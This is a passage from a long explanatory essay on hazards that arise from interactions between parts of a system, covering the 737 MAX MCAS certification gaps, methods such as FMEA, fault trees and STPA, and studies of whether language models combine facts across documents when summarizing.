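Even a pilot who responded in four seconds would have faced the next activation. Boeing had considered this and concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. An incomplete correction, however, would leave an error that accumulated. If a crew undid only two degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would end each cycle half a degree further nose-down, and after four cycles it would be two degrees out of trim before MCAS began its fifth command. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated activations, a Boeing engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could "over time find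 themselves in a large mistrim".

The false angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and put wrong airspeeds and altitudes on the displays. Boeing's analysis of an unwanted MCAS activation did not adequately allow for these distractions. Its assumptions about how crews handle a faulty angle-of-attack sensor came from earlier models, which had no MCAS. Each analysis therefore assumed an easier situation than the one the pilots faced. Only someone who noticed that a single fault would cause both the MCAS activation and the distractions could have seen the difference.

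Boeing examined combined failures in its single and multiple failure analysis. For the angle-of-attack sensors, engineers analyzed one worst case, in which one sensor had failed and the other gave false readings. They had already rated that case catastrophic, so they saw no need to revise the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. Because they analyzed only the worst case, they left out a single false reading, which was less severe on earlier aircraft but much more likely, since it takes one fault instead of two. Boeing kept the analysis internal.

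### Where the missing knowledge was

The facts that would have exposed the hazard were missing from the reviewers' view for different reasons.

| Fact or claim | What the record held before certification | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS read a single sensor | The design documents, with the submitted description of MCAS in pieces | Never joined |
| One false reading also causes a stall warning and wrong displays | Engineers knew of such effects but did not combine them with MCAS | Never joined |
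| MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and worked at low speed | Internal requirements from March 2016, but a safety assessment for the older version | Out of date |
| Crews respond in four seconds and trim fully each time | A design assumption | False in both accidents |
| Pilots of the MAX would be experienced on the NG | An argument for keeping older design features | False for some crews |
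| A test pilot took more than ten seconds | Internal sheets only | Never submitted |
| How ordinary crews cope with all the alarms and repeated activations together | Nothing, because nobody had tested it | Recorded nowhere |

The safety assessment was outdated because it stopped at Revision C of Boeing's requirements for MCAS, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not redo the assessment because it regarded high speed as the critical case. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Some of the certification plans also lacked the low-speed function. Such documents may have been correct when written, but nothing in their text shows a later reader that the design has changed.

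Summarizing had already removed some of the evidence. Boeing's functional hazard assessment listed what could go wrong with each function and how serious it would be. The FAA received only a summary of it, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's coordination sheets, so anyone at the FAA who summarized further would have been working without them.

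The aircraft in the Lion Air crash carried a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody caught the error. The certification documents could not have recorded this mistake because it was made after certification. They could have stated that sensors sometimes give false readings, and the analysis needed only that general point.

### What a perfect summary could have shown

Neither group of investigators considered this question, so any answer is an inference from their reports. A reader who merged every document that Boeing submitted, without omissions or errors of logic, would have had a better chance of finding the hazard in the link from the sensor to the stabilizer than anywhere else. If the scattered descriptions together showed that MCAS used one sensor, the reader could have written in the summary that a single false reading would push the nose down while the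 stall warning was going off. That hazard would be derivable, since it follows from the submitted facts and the general knowledge that sensors fail.

It is uncertain whether the certification documents contained enough information to reveal the hazard. The panel remarked that the architecture was fragmented among several documents, which suggests that the information was there. But it also judged that the documents would not have made engineers aware of the signal inputs, which suggests that some of it was missing. Even then, the summary could have warned that if MCAS relied on one sensor, a fault in that sensor could move the stabilizer.

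The panel believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded an issue paper on MCAS, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. This suggests that combining the information would have helped, though the panel formed its view after two crashes had drawn attention to the problem. The repair of the aircraft offers some firmer evidence. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed an integrated safety assessment of MCAS, they found another hazard, an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computer that a pilot would have had to counter in time. Boeing added a cross-check between the computers. But those reviewers could question the designers and run tests, and by August 2020 the FAA had spent more than 60,000 hours on the whole review.

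Even a perfect summary would probably have been wrong about how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. Its best source was a safety assessment of the high-speed version, which had a limit of 0.6 degrees. A reader could have noticed a conflict only if another submitted document mentioned the low-speed version. Boeing says that it gave regulators this information, so a summary that included Boeing's messages might have flagged the contradiction. Without them, the summary would have accurately described an outdated design.

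A summary would also have kept the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing used the same assumptions about crews for its other models, so more of its documents would have contained the same ones without adding evidence. A careful reader might have asked what happens if the pilot takes ten seconds, and could have worked out the answer by multiplication, but could not have known that a Boeing pilot had taken that long.

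Adding Boeing's internal emails to the certification documents might not have revealed the hazard. In December 2015 an engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When the subject came up again the following June, a colleague answered that if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, "MCAS shuts down immediately". The answer was wrong, but a summary could have reported it accurately and made the danger look already resolved. To catch the error, the reader would have needed the software requirements and a reason to check them against the email.

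## How do safety engineers search for hazards between parts?

Safety engineers search for hazards with procedures that each apply a fixed series of questions to a design, so they don't have to rely on someone noticing a hazard while reading. The older procedures start from something that goes wrong, such as a part that breaks or a flow that stops. A newer one, STPA, starts from the commands that the parts of a system send one another.

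### Starting from failures and deviations

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system, how each can fail, and the consequences in a long table. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a system that brakes a car automatically when a collision is near. One row covers the brake actuator, which has to hand over from automatic to manual braking. If manual braking does not come on, possibly because of a software defect, the car could crash. The analyst scored this failure 5 out of 5 for severity, 4 for probability and 4 for how hard the defect would be to detect. The product of these scores, 80 out of a possible 125, is the risk priority number. A row about an attacker who imitates a sensor had the same severity score but a risk priority number of only 15, because the analyst thought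 the attack very unlikely.

FMEA covers some interactions, because the analyst treats the effect of a part's failure as a failure of the assembly that contains it, and so on up through the system. But each row of the table starts from a single failure. If fifty components can each fail in four ways, the table has 200 rows, and covering every pair of failures in different components would take 19,600 more.

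An interaction hazard in which nothing fails may not get a row. On Mars Polar Lander, the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs sprang out, and engineers who knew these sensors expected it. An analyst listing the ways such a sensor can fail would probably have written "always on" and "always off". The project's engineers considered a sensor that was always on, and their software handled it correctly.

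A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, asks which events could combine to produce it, and joins them with "and" or "or". The analyst then repeats the question for each of those events until reaching causes that need no further explanation. The smallest combinations of these causes that produce the unwanted event are the *minimal cut sets*.

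A fault tree can distinguish the hypothetical plants North and South, even though their files are identical. Let *M* and *B* stand for a breakdown of the main pump and the backup, and *S*<sub>M</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> for a loss of electricity to each. Cooling stops if (*M* or *S*<sub>M</sub>) and (*B* or *S*<sub>B</sub>). At South, where the supplies are separate, this gives four cut sets of two events each. At North, *S*<sub>M</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> are the same event, *S*, so the expression simplifies to *S* or (*M* and *B*). If the events are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given month, South loses cooling in about four months out of a million and North in about one out of a thousand, or about 250 times as often.

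The algebra shows the hazard only after the analyst has written the same *S* in both branches, which requires knowing about the wiring.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real dependence of this kind. An aircraft battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Valves should have opened to let fans clear the smoke, but the battery fault had also shut down the unit that powered them.

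Fault trees and FMEA work best when failures are random, such as a bearing wearing out. On the lander, a false signal that lasted long enough would always set the touchdown marker, so there was no failure rate to put in a fault tree. Leveson notes that JPL's review board recommended both methods and redundancy after the accident, and argues that these measures are not very effective against design errors, the only kind software has. A second computer running the same code would also have shut down the engines.

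In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which the chemical industry uses widely, a team of five or six people from different disciplines reviews a design section by section. They combine quantities such as flow or temperature with guide words such as "no", "more" or "early", and discuss the possible causes and effects of each deviation. This can reveal hazards that arise even when every part meets its specification. In the case of the pump whose controller leaves it running too long with its inlet valve closed, someone would propose "no flow" at the inlet, the control engineer would mention the low-tank rule, and the pump engineer would object that the pump can't run that long with the valve closed.

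A HAZOP team might have done the same for the lander by applying "early" to the touchdown signal, if someone who knew about the leg test had been in the room. But Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, point out that different guide words can lead to the same deviation, which wastes effort, and that a HAZOP team cannot accurately identify every combination of causes. These engineers at the car maker BYD rate FMEA and fault trees "poor" on interactions between components, HAZOP "medium" and STPA "excellent". The ratings are their judgement about automated driving, not measurements.

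### Safety as a problem of control

According to Leveson and Thomas, the older methods rely on decomposition, in which engineers study the parts separately and then combine the results. This works for weight, since the weights of the parts add up to the total. For other properties, it works only if each part behaves in the system as it does alone, there are no feedback loops, and engineers can examine interactions two at a time and add them up. Merging component documents into an overview relies on much the same conditions. The lander did not meet them, because its early shutdown required the combination of a springing leg, a sensor, an early start to the readings and a marker that no code cleared.

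Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping a system within limits. To do this, a person or device has to give the right commands, which requires accurate information. Control may fail because of a broken part, but also because of a wrong requirement, a missing signal or a confused operator. STAMP explains accidents, and engineers built a procedure on it for finding hazards, called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA).

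### The lander's descent in four steps

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA with the example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA's four steps also apply to Mars Polar Lander, although hindsight makes each easier than it would have been in 1997.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Here the loss to prevent is the loss of the mission. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system, such as "the lander reaches the surface too fast" or "the lander tips over on the surface". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because an analyst who starts with "sensor failure" may overlook causes that involve no failure. They also suggest usually listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The analyst can then invert a hazard to get a constraint, such as a maximum speed at touchdown.

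Engineers next draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a *control algorithm*, the rules by which it chooses commands, and a *process model*, its stored picture of the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call this picture the controller's beliefs, even when the controller is software. In the lander's diagram, the flight software is above the descent engines. One of its commands is "shut down engines", and its feedback includes the radar altitude and the signals from the legs. Engineers on Earth can't command the lander during the descent, so nobody can cancel a wrong command.

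The analyst uses a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The software has to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, so it needs feedback on whether the lander has touched down. Engine shutdown therefore depends on a single yes-or-no entry in the process model.

In the third step the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

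| Type of unsafe control action | "Shut down engines" on the lander | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The software does not send it after touchdown | The thrust can tip the lander over |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software sends it while the lander is above the surface | The lander falls |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software sends it more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | The thrust can tip the lander over |
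| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because the command has no duration | None |

The early shutdown is in the second row. An analyst could also list it under "too early", or treat thrust as a continuous command that stopped too soon. The choice of row matters little as long as the hazard appears in one.

Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry include the real circumstances that make the command dangerous. For example, "The software shuts down the engines while the lander is above the surface" is correct, but "The software shuts down the engines because it wrongly believes the lander has landed" already contains one explanation, which may lead an analyst to neglect others.

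Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if the design has a safeguard against it, since the safeguard might not work. An analyst following STPA on the lander project would therefore have had to explain how an early shutdown could occur, even though the rule against using the sensor data above 40 metres looked like a safeguard against it.

Finding those explanations, called *loss scenarios*, is the fourth step. A controller may give an unsafe command because it is broken, its rules are flawed, another controller sent it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. The lander's process model was wrong because the stored marker indicated a landing that had not happened. The analyst then traces the feedback for anything other than the ground that could switch on a leg sensor, such as the jolt of the legs springing out. That jolt happens at about 1,500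 metres, long before the software is allowed to act on the sensors. The signal still matters at 40 metres because the software stores the marker and never clears it, and the scenario must include this too.

The brake example in Leveson and Thomas has a similar scenario. When an aircraft's anti-skid system is operating, the wheel speed can briefly read zero. The automatic brake controller may register this as a stop and fail to brake while the aircraft is still rolling. An analyst who remembered that case would probably ask about brief false signals on a spacecraft too. Analysts also look for correct commands that are not carried out properly, for example because a wire is loose or a valve sticks.

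### What STPA needs from the documents

In STPA, analysts start from a loss and work down to its possible causes. Fault trees also start from a loss, but they usually branch into failures, whereas STPA analysts examine commands and the information behind them. This keeps the number of opening questions manageable. A system with 30 commands has 120 cells to fill, compared with 7,350 possible shared dependencies among 50 components. However, one cell can hold several entries, and each entry needs its own scenarios. Zhong and colleagues cite an analysis that listed 33 unsafe control actions for a single adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

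The search also requires a control structure, which component documents seldom supply. A pump's manual explains how the pump responds to a start signal, but usually not which devices can send that signal or what information they act on. A reader can reconstruct some of this by matching the outputs in one document with the inputs in another, which is itself an inference from both documents together. For the lander, the system requirements and the software specification would have supplied most of the control structure. For the 737 MAX, it is uncertain whether the certification documents identified all the inputs to MCAS.

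Wong and colleagues, as described by Zhong and colleagues, say that the difficulty of building control structures has slowed the spread of STPA, and they propose starting from existing flowcharts. Leveson and Thomas list the system description that STPA produces as one of its benefits, because such a description is "often missing or difficult to find".

Once the diagram exists, the analyst can go back to the documents with much narrower questions. An analyst who asks what could switch on a touchdown sensor in flight can find the answer in the leg deployment test report. At North and South, an analyst would ask what could stop the pumps from running when the controller orders them to. Leveson and Thomas list loss of power as one cause, so the analyst would look for the power supply, find no record of it, and have to ask the plant's staff. STPA gives people a better chance of writing the conditional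 sentence that prompts someone to check, but it does not make an undetermined hazard derivable.

Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure diagram does not usually show that two components are close together or that fire could spread between them. The food factory where one crew pours bleach and another pours acid into the same drain is a borderline case. An analyst who drew the drain as a process controlled by both crews would see two controllers with no arrow between them, an arrangement that Leveson and Thomas say can cause coordination problems. An analyst who thought of the drain as part of the building would probably leave it out.

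### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they mention, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They report that in some cases there had been an accident the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Such a blind test would be the most convincing evidence. However, their handbook deliberately omits references and directs readers to workshop presentations for some of these evaluations, so the claims are hard to assess.

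The published comparisons from aerospace mostly agree with them. In a study summarised by Sulaman and colleagues, Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) compared an STPA analysis of Japan's H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station, with the fault trees that engineers had used to certify it. STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees, along with others that involved software, system design and the integration of the parts. In aviation, Fleming and colleagues examined a procedure that lets airliners make altitude changes over the ocean that the usual separation rules would prevent. They found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a third study, which compared STPA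 with the aviation industry's recommended assessment process on a wheel-brake system. STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations.

Leveson co-authored all three. Her team also had the advantage of starting after the official analysis was finished, and nobody counted how many of the extra causes would have mattered in practice. Still, other engineers can check each of the 19 requirements missing from the official documents.

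In a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three teams of seven. Each team used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system). For each method, the teams had two hours of training and two hours of working time, and wrote down the safety requirements they thought the software should meet.

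| Method | Mean share of requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

STPA came first on both measures, and the differences in effectiveness and time were statistically significant. It took 23% longer than FMEA but still produced about 10% more requirements per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, but the three shares add up to exactly 1, so they are only portions of what the students reported. Without an independent list of real requirements to compare them with, the experiment cannot show how many requirements everyone missed. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Each team handed in one joint report per task, so each method's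 score comes from three reports.

Sulaman and colleagues wanted a comparison that did not come from the method's developers, and they used the braking system described above. One author had already analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper, and another, who had long industrial experience, carried out the FMEA without looking at the earlier results. Both worked from the same description, taken from patents and published literature, and both took about the same time. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21.

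Converting the paper's percentages back into hazards shows where the methods differed. A hazard can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Found with both | STPA only | FMEA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Interaction between components | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The paper's text gives 13 shared hazards because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two rows of the FMEA. The authors concluded that the methods deliver similar results and complement each other. The overall results are similar, but FMEA alone found eight hazards, which contradicts the idea that STPA always covers everything the older methods do. STPA did better on interaction hazards, finding all five while FMEA found three, and it gave more detailed causes, including delayed messages. But two extra hazards on one simple system could easily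 be due to differences between the two authors, who each applied one method and also sorted the hazards into categories. Neither method found any hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

In both the Stuttgart experiment and the braking study, the analysts used written descriptions to find interaction hazards, or at least requirements that would prevent them. But those descriptions covered the whole system and explained how its parts connected. Neither study tested whether analysts could have pieced together the same information from separate component documents.

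Evidence from the nuclear industry is thinner. Zhong and colleagues report a case study of standby cooling for a refuelling pool in which STPA could identify all the hazard scenarios that engineers had previously found with FMEA and other methods, a weaker result than finding more. Slides entitled *Evaluating Hazard Analysis Of A Distributed Digital System For Nuclear Reactor Safety* call fault trees and design FMEA "ineffective" as digital systems gain more connections and hidden dependencies. A document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, suggests that STPA could streamline the review of digital controls by connecting the analysis closely to the regulations.

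Functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider what happens when each function goes wrong, has also been compared directly with STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy systems.

### Cost, judgement and completeness

Critics of STPA can point out that the Stuttgart students needed more time for it than for either older method, and that the braking study found no time saving. Supporters such as Fleming and colleagues, writing about aviation, argue that FMEA analysts start by listing every failure, including those that could never lead to a hazard, whereas STPA analysts can stop as soon as they find an effective remedy. This implies that STPA should compare better with FMEA as systems grow, which two small systems cannot test. STPA also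 takes less effort if engineers begin before they have settled the design. According to Leveson and Thomas, one controller, one command and one controlled process are enough to start with.

STPA gives no risk score, so an analyst may end up with a long, unranked list of scenarios. Zhong and colleagues therefore rate the severity, exposure and controllability of each unsafe control action before they look for causes, which narrows the work. But analysts then have to judge how serious a hazard is before they understand how it could happen. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and a ranking based on that rating would have put it too low.

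The quality of the result also depends on the analyst. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, calls the analysis people produce after a short tutorial "superficial". Full training takes about 40 hours, and participants have to meet 25 criteria on a real system. The students in Stuttgart had two hours, so they may have shown less than STPA can do. They had equally little training in the other methods, though, and a method that takes a week to learn will often be used badly. STPA links every entry in the analysis to a hazard and a loss, so a second person can follow the reasoning and object to it, but this helps much less with finding missing entries than with correcting wrong ones.

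Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". The claim is reasonable, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only these types, which are the columns of the table. It does not guarantee that the analyst has listed every controller and command, or thought of every circumstance in which a command is dangerous. The analysis can expose some omissions and mistakes. If an unsafe command does not lead to any listed hazard, a hazard may be missing, and an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will usually meet the same problem again in the fourth step. The older methods have no proof of completeness either, since nobody can be sure of having listed every way in which a part can fail.

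The braking study allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, with a smaller overlap implying a larger population. The STPA analyst found 22 of the 30 distinct hazards and the FMEA analyst found 19, with 11 in common, which gives an estimated total of 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards, or eight that neither found. The formula assumes that the two searches were independent, but the methods direct attention to different things and both analysts read the same description, so the true number missed could be well above or below eight.

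The choice of system boundary can hide a hazard before the analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The state's ferries carry cars with their engines off. When the ferries reached port, the rental cars would not start, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. A page about the device and a page about the ferry would have been enough to predict this. But Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to draw the boundary around the parts that they have some control over. The ferry operator had no control over the device, and the rental company had no control over the ferries, so each could have analyzed its own system carefully without seeing both pages.

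## Do language models draw conclusions across documents, or only recombine them?

Language models can draw conclusions from several documents at once when given the relevant facts and a specific question. They do worse when they have to find those facts in long texts, and common methods of producing a system overview discard many of the facts before a model can compare them. There is much less evidence about what a model infers when a user asks only for a summary.

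In the case of the rental cars that would not start on the ferry, neither company had reason to read the page about the anti-theft device alongside the page about the ferry. A model could easily do so if the software that prepares the overview gives it both pages at once.

### How software makes an overview

The simplest method is to put every document into one prompt and ask for a summary. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its *context window*, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). If the documents don't fit, someone has to cut them or choose another method.

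Summarizing in stages gets around the limit. In the hierarchical version, the model summarizes each document, then merges the summaries in groups until only one remains. In the incremental version, it reads the documents in order and revises a running summary after each one.

Retrieval is a third method, in which a search program ranks the documents by their relevance to a question and passes only the top ones to the model. This suits questions that a few passages can answer, but a request for an overview isn't about any particular passage.

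Researchers at Microsoft built GraphRAG to answer questions about a whole collection of documents. The software first cuts the documents into overlapping 600-token chunks (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024, *From Local to Global*). A model lists the entities in each chunk, by default people, places, organizations and the like, and describes the relationships between them. The software then merges repeated mentions, so that each entity becomes one node in a network and each relationship becomes a link. An algorithm divides the network into communities of closely connected nodes, and divides those into smaller communities. The model summarizes the smallest communities first, then builds the summaries of larger communities from those of the smaller ones.

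When a user asks a question, the model writes a partial answer from each batch of community summaries and scores each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers that score 0, and the model combines the highest-scoring ones into a final answer.

Grouping text by entity instead of by document could help reveal interaction hazards. In the food factory where one crew pours bleach into a drain and another pours acid into it, the drain would become a node linked to both crews if someone had told the model to extract drains. The bleach and the acid would then probably fall into the same community, and the model would summarize them together.

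Several design choices make this harder. The software that Edge and colleagues tested matches entities by their exact names, so "floor drain 3" and "the drain by the bottling line" would be two nodes. They argue that duplicates usually end up in the same community anyway. If a community has too much text for the context window, the software adds the best-connected nodes and links first, so a drain that appears in only two procedures would come late. In larger communities it replaces detailed descriptions with shorter summaries, which is again summarizing in stages.

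Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts and news articles, with more than a million tokens in each collection. A model wrote 125 broad questions about each collection, and a model judged which of two answers was better. Methods that covered the whole collection, including GraphRAG, beat ordinary retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72% to 83% of comparisons. Their answers also contained more factual claims, about 31 to 34 on average, compared with 25 or 26 for ordinary retrieval. But GraphRAG did not differ significantly in number of claims from a simpler method without a network, in which the model answered from shuffled chunks of the original texts and then merged its answers. GraphRAG's clearest advantage was that its top-level summaries needed over 97% fewer tokens per question than the original texts.

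Counting claims does not show whether any of them was a conclusion the sources had not stated. The Microsoft team also did not compare how often the methods made things up.

### What staged summarizing loses

A model that summarizes a pump manual without information about the plant's controller may omit the manual's 30-second limit. It may likewise omit the 60-second delay when it summarizes the plant's specification without the manual, and losing either figure hides the fire hazard.

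Suppose each detail has a 30% chance of appearing in the summary of its own document, independently of the others. If a hazard depends on two details, both will appear in the summaries 9% of the time. If it depends on three, all three will appear 2.7% of the time. The early engine shutdown on Mars Polar Lander depended on about five details.

| Chance that each detail survives | Two details | Three details | Five details |
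|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 72.9% | 59% |

In practice the details are unlikely to be independent. If the user tells the model to keep every time limit, both pump figures will probably stay in the summary, and if the model tends to drop numbers, it will probably drop both. This correlation raises the chance that both details are kept, but never above the chance for a single detail, which is 30% in the first row.

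Merging summaries in more stages loses more detail. If a model merges 64 summaries in pairs, it needs six rounds to produce a single text. Two neighbouring documents meet in the first round, but about half of all possible pairs sit in opposite halves of the collection and meet only in the last. Before then, each detail has to survive its own document's summary and five merges. If nine details in ten survive each step, a given detail remains 53% of the time, and two details from a pair of documents both remain 28% of the time. Placing related documents next to each other would help, but someone would have to know in advance which ones are related.

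Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, measured such losses on three sets of mostly news articles, averaging 76 to 186 documents per summary. They gave several open models up to 128,000 tokens and compared the outputs with reference summaries. The best intermediate summaries contained far more of the reference content than the final ones. They also contained more than summaries written from the full text, so putting everything into one prompt lost information too. The hierarchical summaries grew more abstract at each level and often dropped names and numbers. In the incremental method, models included important facts and later dropped them while processing less important documents.

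One of the two researchers then compared the four methods on 62 examples without knowing which method had produced which summary. The researcher could choose more than one method as best or worst.

| Method | Times rated best | Times rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45 | 4 |
| All documents in one prompt | 28 | 10 |
| Incremental | 18 | 21 |
| Hierarchical | 13 | 44 |

Retrieval had an advantage because each summary in this set answered a stated question. The models date from 2024, although a preliminary test of Google's Gemini 1.5 showed similar trends. The measurements probably understate the problem for hazards because they cover facts that the writer of the reference summary considered important. The pump's 30-second limit looks unimportant until someone compares it with the controller's delay.

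### Summaries of film reviews and clinical trials

*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether summaries combine their sources. The test used reviews of 9,095 films from Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff write a short consensus for each film. The site also publishes the share of reviews that were positive. That share can only be worked out from the reviews together, so conveying it in a summary requires a simple joint inference.

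The researchers trained a separate program to score the sentiment of a text and measured how closely each summary's sentiment followed the share of positive reviews. They reported R², which is 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.697 for summaries by website staff, between 0.158 and 0.611 for models the researchers had trained for the task, and 0.808 for GPT-4. The researchers were not sure why GPT-4 did so well, but noted that its summaries were about four times as long as the human ones.

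The results were less favourable when the researchers shuffled the reviews and asked for new summaries. The order of the reviews shouldn't affect the consensus, but the sentiment of the summaries changed from one order to another, and in reviews of medical evidence some models reversed their conclusion.

For films with mixed reviews, the researchers then deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on, and did the same with the negative ones. The summaries changed too little in response, often staying clearly positive or clearly negative until the mix had changed a great deal. GPT-4's R² fell to 0.457, below that of several smaller models. The researchers could only speculate about the cause. One possibility was that GPT-4 had seen the original summaries during training, in which case its high score on the unaltered reviews would partly reflect memory.

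Finding hazards requires sensitivity to small changes in the sources. If an engineer corrects the pump's limit from 300 seconds to 30, nearly every word in the file stays the same, but a correct overview must now include a fire warning.

DeYoung and colleagues ran a similar test on about 2,600 systematic reviews, which pool clinical trials of a treatment. They used an automatic tool to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect. GPT-4's summaries agreed with the pooled statistics 64% of the time and human-written ones 68.6%, though the tool made mistakes. When the researchers removed trials so that the correct conclusion changed, GPT-4's agreement fell to 53%.

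They also found a partial remedy, in which a model wrote several different summaries and a separate program chose the one whose sentiment best matched an estimate made directly from the reviews, or rejected them all. This improved the film summaries of every trained model in the test but barely changed GPT-4's. The method requires calculating the right answer in advance, which is possible for an average of film reviews but not for a hazard that nobody has identified.

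### When all the facts are in view

The HiddenBench benchmark comes closer to the problem of interaction hazards. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted it from a method that social psychologists use to study groups. Four agents, each a copy of a language model, exchange messages and choose one of several options. All four receive shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each also receives facts that the others lack.

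In one task, the agents must decide where to send evacuees. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has volunteers and lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is North Hill. The danger on the bridge follows from the river level and the dam together, so it is effectively a derivable hazard.

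Across 15 models and 65 tasks, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When the facts were divided among agents, they chose correctly only 30.1% of the time after discussion. Groups of people also did three of the tasks.

| Three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
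| All facts given to each member | 60.4% | 73.3% |

When GPT-4.1 had every fact on one page, it did at least as well as the human participants. The overall figure of 80.7% partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. This selection did not determine how much a discussion would help.

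Li and colleagues then tested where the agents failed. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% after ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the software attached each agent's facts to its first message. When an extra agent instead summarized, after each round, everything the others had disclosed, they scored only 24.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.2% with forced disclosure and 71.3% with the summarizer. The agents could combine facts once they had them, but had difficulty getting the facts into the discussion.

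Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone shares than on facts only one member has, and find the right answer less often as a result.

This is directly relevant to systems that assign a separate agent to each document, as *SPD-RAG* (2026) proposes. Like a staged summarizer, each agent has to decide what to pass on without knowing what the others have read. Larger groups did worse in HiddenBench, where accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents and 2.3% with seven, although the groups worked on different tasks.

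Results also depend on the model. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of imaginary places and let them answer that the statements were inconsistent. Such statements can conflict as a set even though any two of them agree. For example, if A is north of B and B is north of C, then C cannot be north of A. GPT-4o recognised the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases. The newer o1-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering, recognised it in 91.3% and 99%. Results for older models are therefore a poor guide to what current ones can infer from a short list of facts.

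### Finding the facts that belong together

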